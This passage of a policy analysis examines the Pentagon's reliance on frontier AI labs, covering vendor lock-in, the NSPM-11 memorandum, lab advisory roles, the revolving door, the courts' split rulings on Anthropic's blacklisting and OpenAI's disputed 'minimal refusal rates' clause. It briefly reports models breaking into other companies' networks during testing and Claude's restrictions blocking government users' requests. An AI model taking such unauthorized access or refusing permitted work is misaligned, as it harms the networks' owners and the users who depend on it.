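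The Pentagon therefore has three separate alternatives for work that needs the strongest models, and NVIDIA and Reflection could bring the total to five for simpler work. Three is a large improvement on one, but another break like the one with Anthropic would leave two. The three are also not fully independent of the other companies on the list, since Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI.

Google also runs data centres for customers, so the Pentagon has four cloud computing companies to choose from. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have shared its main cloud contract since 2022. That choice helps with new work, but not much with a system that programmers have already built around one of the four.

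The market is less open than the number of vendors might suggest. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* examined 1,743 federal AI contracts and found that the Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of their potential value, roughly $90 billion. Some 87% of the firms held only one or two contracts, but large vendors dominated the value, and agencies awarded many of the contracts without competition. Brookings takes the many small contracts as a sign that the government is still experimenting. That seems fair, but a small firm that writes software for one Navy office could not replace OpenAI or Palantir. The combined ceilings of the labs' four 2025 agreements are less than 1% of that $90 billion, so most of the money, and probably much of the lock-in, is in other contracts.

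### Safeguards and how far they bind

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for modular systems, in which standard connections let the Pentagon replace one component without rebuilding the others. The strategy binds Pentagon officials because it is an instruction from the defence secretary, but he or a successor can change it at any time. Since 2019, the law has also required major acquisition programmes to use modular designs, but only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it is not obvious how this would apply to a rented language model. A modularity requirement would matter most for Maven, if officials used it to insist that another company's platform could take over the data connections.

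The strategy's 30-day target for fielding new models discourages the Pentagon from keeping an old one out of habit. It may also favour existing suppliers, since a company with cleared staff and an approved cloud can meet the target more easily than a newcomer. And an order doesn't make certification any faster. ChatGPT took more than six months to get from its announcement to GenAI.mil, an unclassified system.

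In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump accused earlier administrations of fostering "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the best models from multiple vendors. He also favoured open-source technology and a mix of large and small suppliers, and allowed agencies to develop AI themselves where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

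Trump ordered the review and set a date for it, but did not say how many vendors count as "multiple". The memorandum is also subject to available funding and creates no right that a company or citizen could enforce in court. If an agency reviewed its procedures and kept buying from one lab, the White House might be disappointed, but no judge could make the agency hold a competition.

Trump was stricter about companies that might cut off the military. His memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no supplier can block or disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, expects the memorandum's aims to become contract requirements. Such requirements protect the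 Pentagon if a supplier wants to cut off service, but they don't reduce the cost of switching to another supplier.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. That could reduce the number of suppliers, which the rest of the memorandum is meant to increase. Officials can grant waivers of up to a year for critical work, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The waiver provision implies that an agency may be unable to leave a supplier at once, even when the president wants it to.

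NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, a Biden-era memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSM-25 as prioritizing cautious governance, whereas Trump prioritizes speed. The public text of NSM-25 asked the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary safety tests of "at least two" frontier models before their release. That passage did not require the Pentagon to buy from two labs.

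The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models under a common framework. Common tests would make it easier to compare a current supplier with its rivals, but the Pentagon could meet this requirement and still buy from a single company. The bill from Senators Warren and Schmitt would go further by requiring competitive awards and government control of data.

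Open-weight models offer a technical safeguard against vendor lock-in. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a customer can run a copy on its own computers and keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or objects to how the military uses it. Agencies can also train the copy further on their own data. The Pentagon still needs engineers to run and test the copy, and the model must be good enough for the job. Sankar says the Pentagon already uses Nemotron, an open-weight model, but there is no public evidence of how much.

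NVIDIA and Palantir offer government agencies a version of Nemotron that runs on Palantir's software, which controls access to the data. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says that agencies will keep control of their data and models. An agency that used this version could do without the three frontier labs for tasks Nemotron handles well, but it would still depend on Palantir.

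## Who has power over whom?

Being able to change suppliers gives the Pentagon some bargaining power, but a lab can also influence the Pentagon through its advice and the people it hires. Unlike an ordinary customer, the government can blacklist a lab or force it to withdraw a product.

### Advice from the sellers

All four labs with 2025 agreements promised the Pentagon "feedback on DoD strategies for frontier AI adoption", according to contract papers that The Intercept obtained. Google agreed to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI". The Pentagon may show the labs its "plans and strategies for future AI adoption". A lab could therefore comment on a plan to buy AI and later compete for the money. Google also agreed to brief officials on how foreign adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

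The labs must also hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict the dangers of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She said the labs' forecasts so far offer little evidence and tend to stress risks that benefit the companies, such as an AI arms race. A military that fears an arms race will probably buy more AI. Khlaaf wants independent assessments instead. She also doubts that the labs are fit to help design guardrails, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other companies' networks during testing.

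The Pentagon asks the labs about risks because it believes they know what is coming. The contracts describe the labs as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and their help as a way "to avoid strategic surprise". The labs' knowledge is a good reason to consult them, since an outside expert can't test a model that a lab hasn't shared, but it is a weaker reason to rely on their conclusions. The Pentagon could require the labs to disclose what they know and ask someone else to judge how serious the risks are.

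Having four advisers helps the Pentagon only on some subjects. Google has good reason to point out flaws in OpenAI's models, but neither company has much reason to tell the Pentagon it needs less frontier AI.

It is hard to tell how much of the advice officials have followed. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a 30-day target for new models, which the labs would like, but it also overrode their usage policies. If the labs had influence over the Pentagon by then, it did not extend to the issue that Anthropic cared about most.

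### The revolving door

On 3 August, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden officials who now work in the AI industry. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, compiled the list. The group's researchers searched for former executive-branch staff who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards, judged seniority from titles and duties, and checked each career against professional biographies and government records.

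Nine days later, the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at more than 100, with 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir. OpenAI's hires include Katrina Mulligan, once a senior defence official for special operations, who now heads its national security partnerships with the government. Sasha Baker, who served at the Defense Department and the National Security Council, works on its national security policy. The group argues that such hires could give OpenAI "a leg up in defense contracting".

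The tracker can't establish whether that is true. It covers only one administration, and its definition of the AI industry includes venture capital firms, consultancies and lobbying groups. It doesn't show whether AI companies hire more former officials than banks or drug companies do. The group also acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out people who had planned to stay in government. To find out whether hiring former officials wins contracts, a researcher would have to compare similar companies' awards before and after they hired one, and the tracker doesn't include this comparison. It also leaves out lab employees who join the Pentagon and officials who own shares in its suppliers.

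Anthropic's hiring and lobbying did not save its Pentagon business. It hired more former Biden officials than any company in the tracker except OpenAI, though they may have had little influence with Trump's appointees. It also spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, against OpenAI's $2.22 million, but some of Anthropic's spending was presumably a response to the blacklisting. The Revolving Door Project is more concerned about the next Democratic administration, when these former officials could return to government and oversee their former employers.

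Senior military and intelligence figures have made similar moves. In 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a newly retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, to its board and its safety and security committee. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US military policy, saw the appointment as another example of the revolving door and a sign that OpenAI was becoming more militarized.

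James Baker ran the Office of Net Assessment, often called the Pentagon's think tank, from 2015 until the Trump administration temporarily closed it in 2025. In May 2026, while the government was removing Anthropic's products, he joined the company to study AI's effects on American institutions and competition with China, according to Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*. He was unlikely to win the company Pentagon contracts at that point, but he brought a decade's experience of advising defence secretaries.

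The Army has also brought in technology executives. In June 2025 it announced that four would become lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201: Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Shyam Sankar of Palantir; and Bob McGrew, who had worked at both Palantir and OpenAI. Axios' *Tech's dance with the Pentagon speeds up* describes the aim as getting Silicon Valley expertise into the defence bureaucracy faster. The conflict of interest is more direct than with a retired general on a board, because an executive can advise the Army while his company sells to the Pentagon. OpenAI won its $200 million agreement in the same month, but that timing doesn't show that the commissions affected the award, and the Detachment 201 project began before Trump's second term.

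### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged him in two courts. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process before punishing it. Much of her reasoning rests on officials' conduct. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model.

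Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after the designation, writing "we are very close here". By August the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company.

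The judge wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and she did not order it to use Claude. She objected to the punishment that went beyond that choice. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Neither side in the California case disputes that Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A lab can shape a model through training and set conditions in a contract, but after delivering the model it has to trust the customer to follow those conditions.

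The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which an agency can exclude an information technology supplier if someone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The agency head must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had met this standard. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, which thought the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. Restrictions Anthropic built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred using Claude in an ongoing overseas military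 operation. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News, she said the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The law's wording gives her some support, because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously", which both suggest bad faith, and Anthropic had put its limits in writing. The majority was more concerned about what might happen in the field, where a refusal at a bad moment could do as much damage as sabotage.

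At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin, by contrast, had reasoned that this could not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, because every lab's model is a black box. If an unpredictable model and an untrusted supplier are enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any of the labs.

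CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government, sees more danger in the supplier's power. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential military AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

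The two rulings can be reconciled. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. But under Lin's ruling, which was still in effect when the appeals court decided, it can't forbid those contractors to use Claude for other work. That protects Anthropic from the worst of what Hegseth threatened.

Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work stayed in force throughout the Washington case. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend it, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

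Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to do this, but three is a small sample for predicting the next one. No decision on the petition was publicly known by early December.

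The government can also put pressure on a lab without using a contract. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, a Lawfare article described the government's new powers over model releases as a de facto licensing system. Having to withdraw its best models could threaten a lab's whole business, while losing the Pentagon would mean losing one customer.

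### What OpenAI may have refused

OpenAI kept its Pentagon work, and a disputed document partly shows how it bargained. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes the document, an expanded version of the 2025 agreement released through the outlet's lawsuit. This version provided for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a request. In a separate document signed on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to a contract version with the same number.

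OpenAI says that the document was an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The government's lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, but withdrew that confirmation within hours, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, and later said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised to supply the correct document, but The Intercept had not received it when it published the article. The outlet disclosed that it is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

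If OpenAI's account is right, it rejected a term the Pentagon wanted and still kept the contract. That would be better evidence of a lab's bargaining power than anything in the Anthropic dispute. If the lawyer's first answer was right, OpenAI accepted the term and has denied it. Either way, the Pentagon proposed a model that would rarely refuse. The same heading appears in the classified agreement of 27 February, but the government redacted the text beneath it.

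### The arithmetic of dependence

Money gives the Pentagon little hold over these companies. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. In late November 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion:

$100 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.2%

Even if the Pentagon spent the whole ceiling in a single year, that would be only 0.4% of OpenAI's annual revenue. When OpenAI signed in June 2025, $100 million would have been 1% of its annual revenue. Its revenue has since grown about fivefold, while the published ceiling has stayed the same.

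Pentagon payments make up 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI could afford to lose them and refuse a demand it found unacceptable. For the same reason, the Pentagon can't discipline OpenAI by withholding payment. The spending is also trivial for the Pentagon, at about 0.01% of its budget, but the Pentagon does need the models.

This helps explain why Hegseth used the designation. Cancelling Anthropic's 2025 agreement would have been a mild punishment. The company told the appeals court that the designation put contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars at risk. Threatening Anthropic's other customers gave the government far more leverage than it had as a buyer. Lin's ruling matters because it limits this kind of pressure.

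The calculation leaves out the classified-network deals of 2026, whose value is undisclosed and may be much higher. A contract can also build a lab's reputation and attract other government customers.

### Who would set the terms of a national project

So far there is better evidence that the government can coerce a lab than that the labs have captured the Pentagon. Hegseth made his threats in a meeting that witnesses described in court, and he carried one of them out. The labs have access to officials, a formal role as advisers and many well-connected employees, but no one has publicly shown that they got the Pentagon to act against its interests. Such influence would be harder to see than a public ban, especially when the government has redacted so much of the contract papers.

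In a national project, the government would probably decide which companies took part and what they could forbid. It has already excluded a lab over conditions the lab set, and one appeals court has upheld the decision. The labs would have more influence over the technical plan, the budget and the assessment of risks, because officials already ask them what the next models will be able to do.

The government can exclude a lab much more easily than it can force one to cooperate. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, but banned the company instead. A national AI project would need the willing effort of a few hundred researchers, who could resign even if their company obeyed an order. Some may be less willing to comply than their employers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, although both companies took on classified work.

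The labs' power over the government depends largely on whether they act together. The government could do without one of the three labs that now offer frontier models for classified work. If all three insisted on the same safety rule or a share of ownership, the government would have to negotiate, unless it was willing to use a slower or weaker model. In February the labs competed for the work instead of acting together.

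An emergency would make the outcome harder to predict. The judges who refused to suspend the designation in April were reluctant to interfere during a war, so a lab that resisted the government in a crisis could expect less help from the courts. But officials would also have less time to check what the labs told them.
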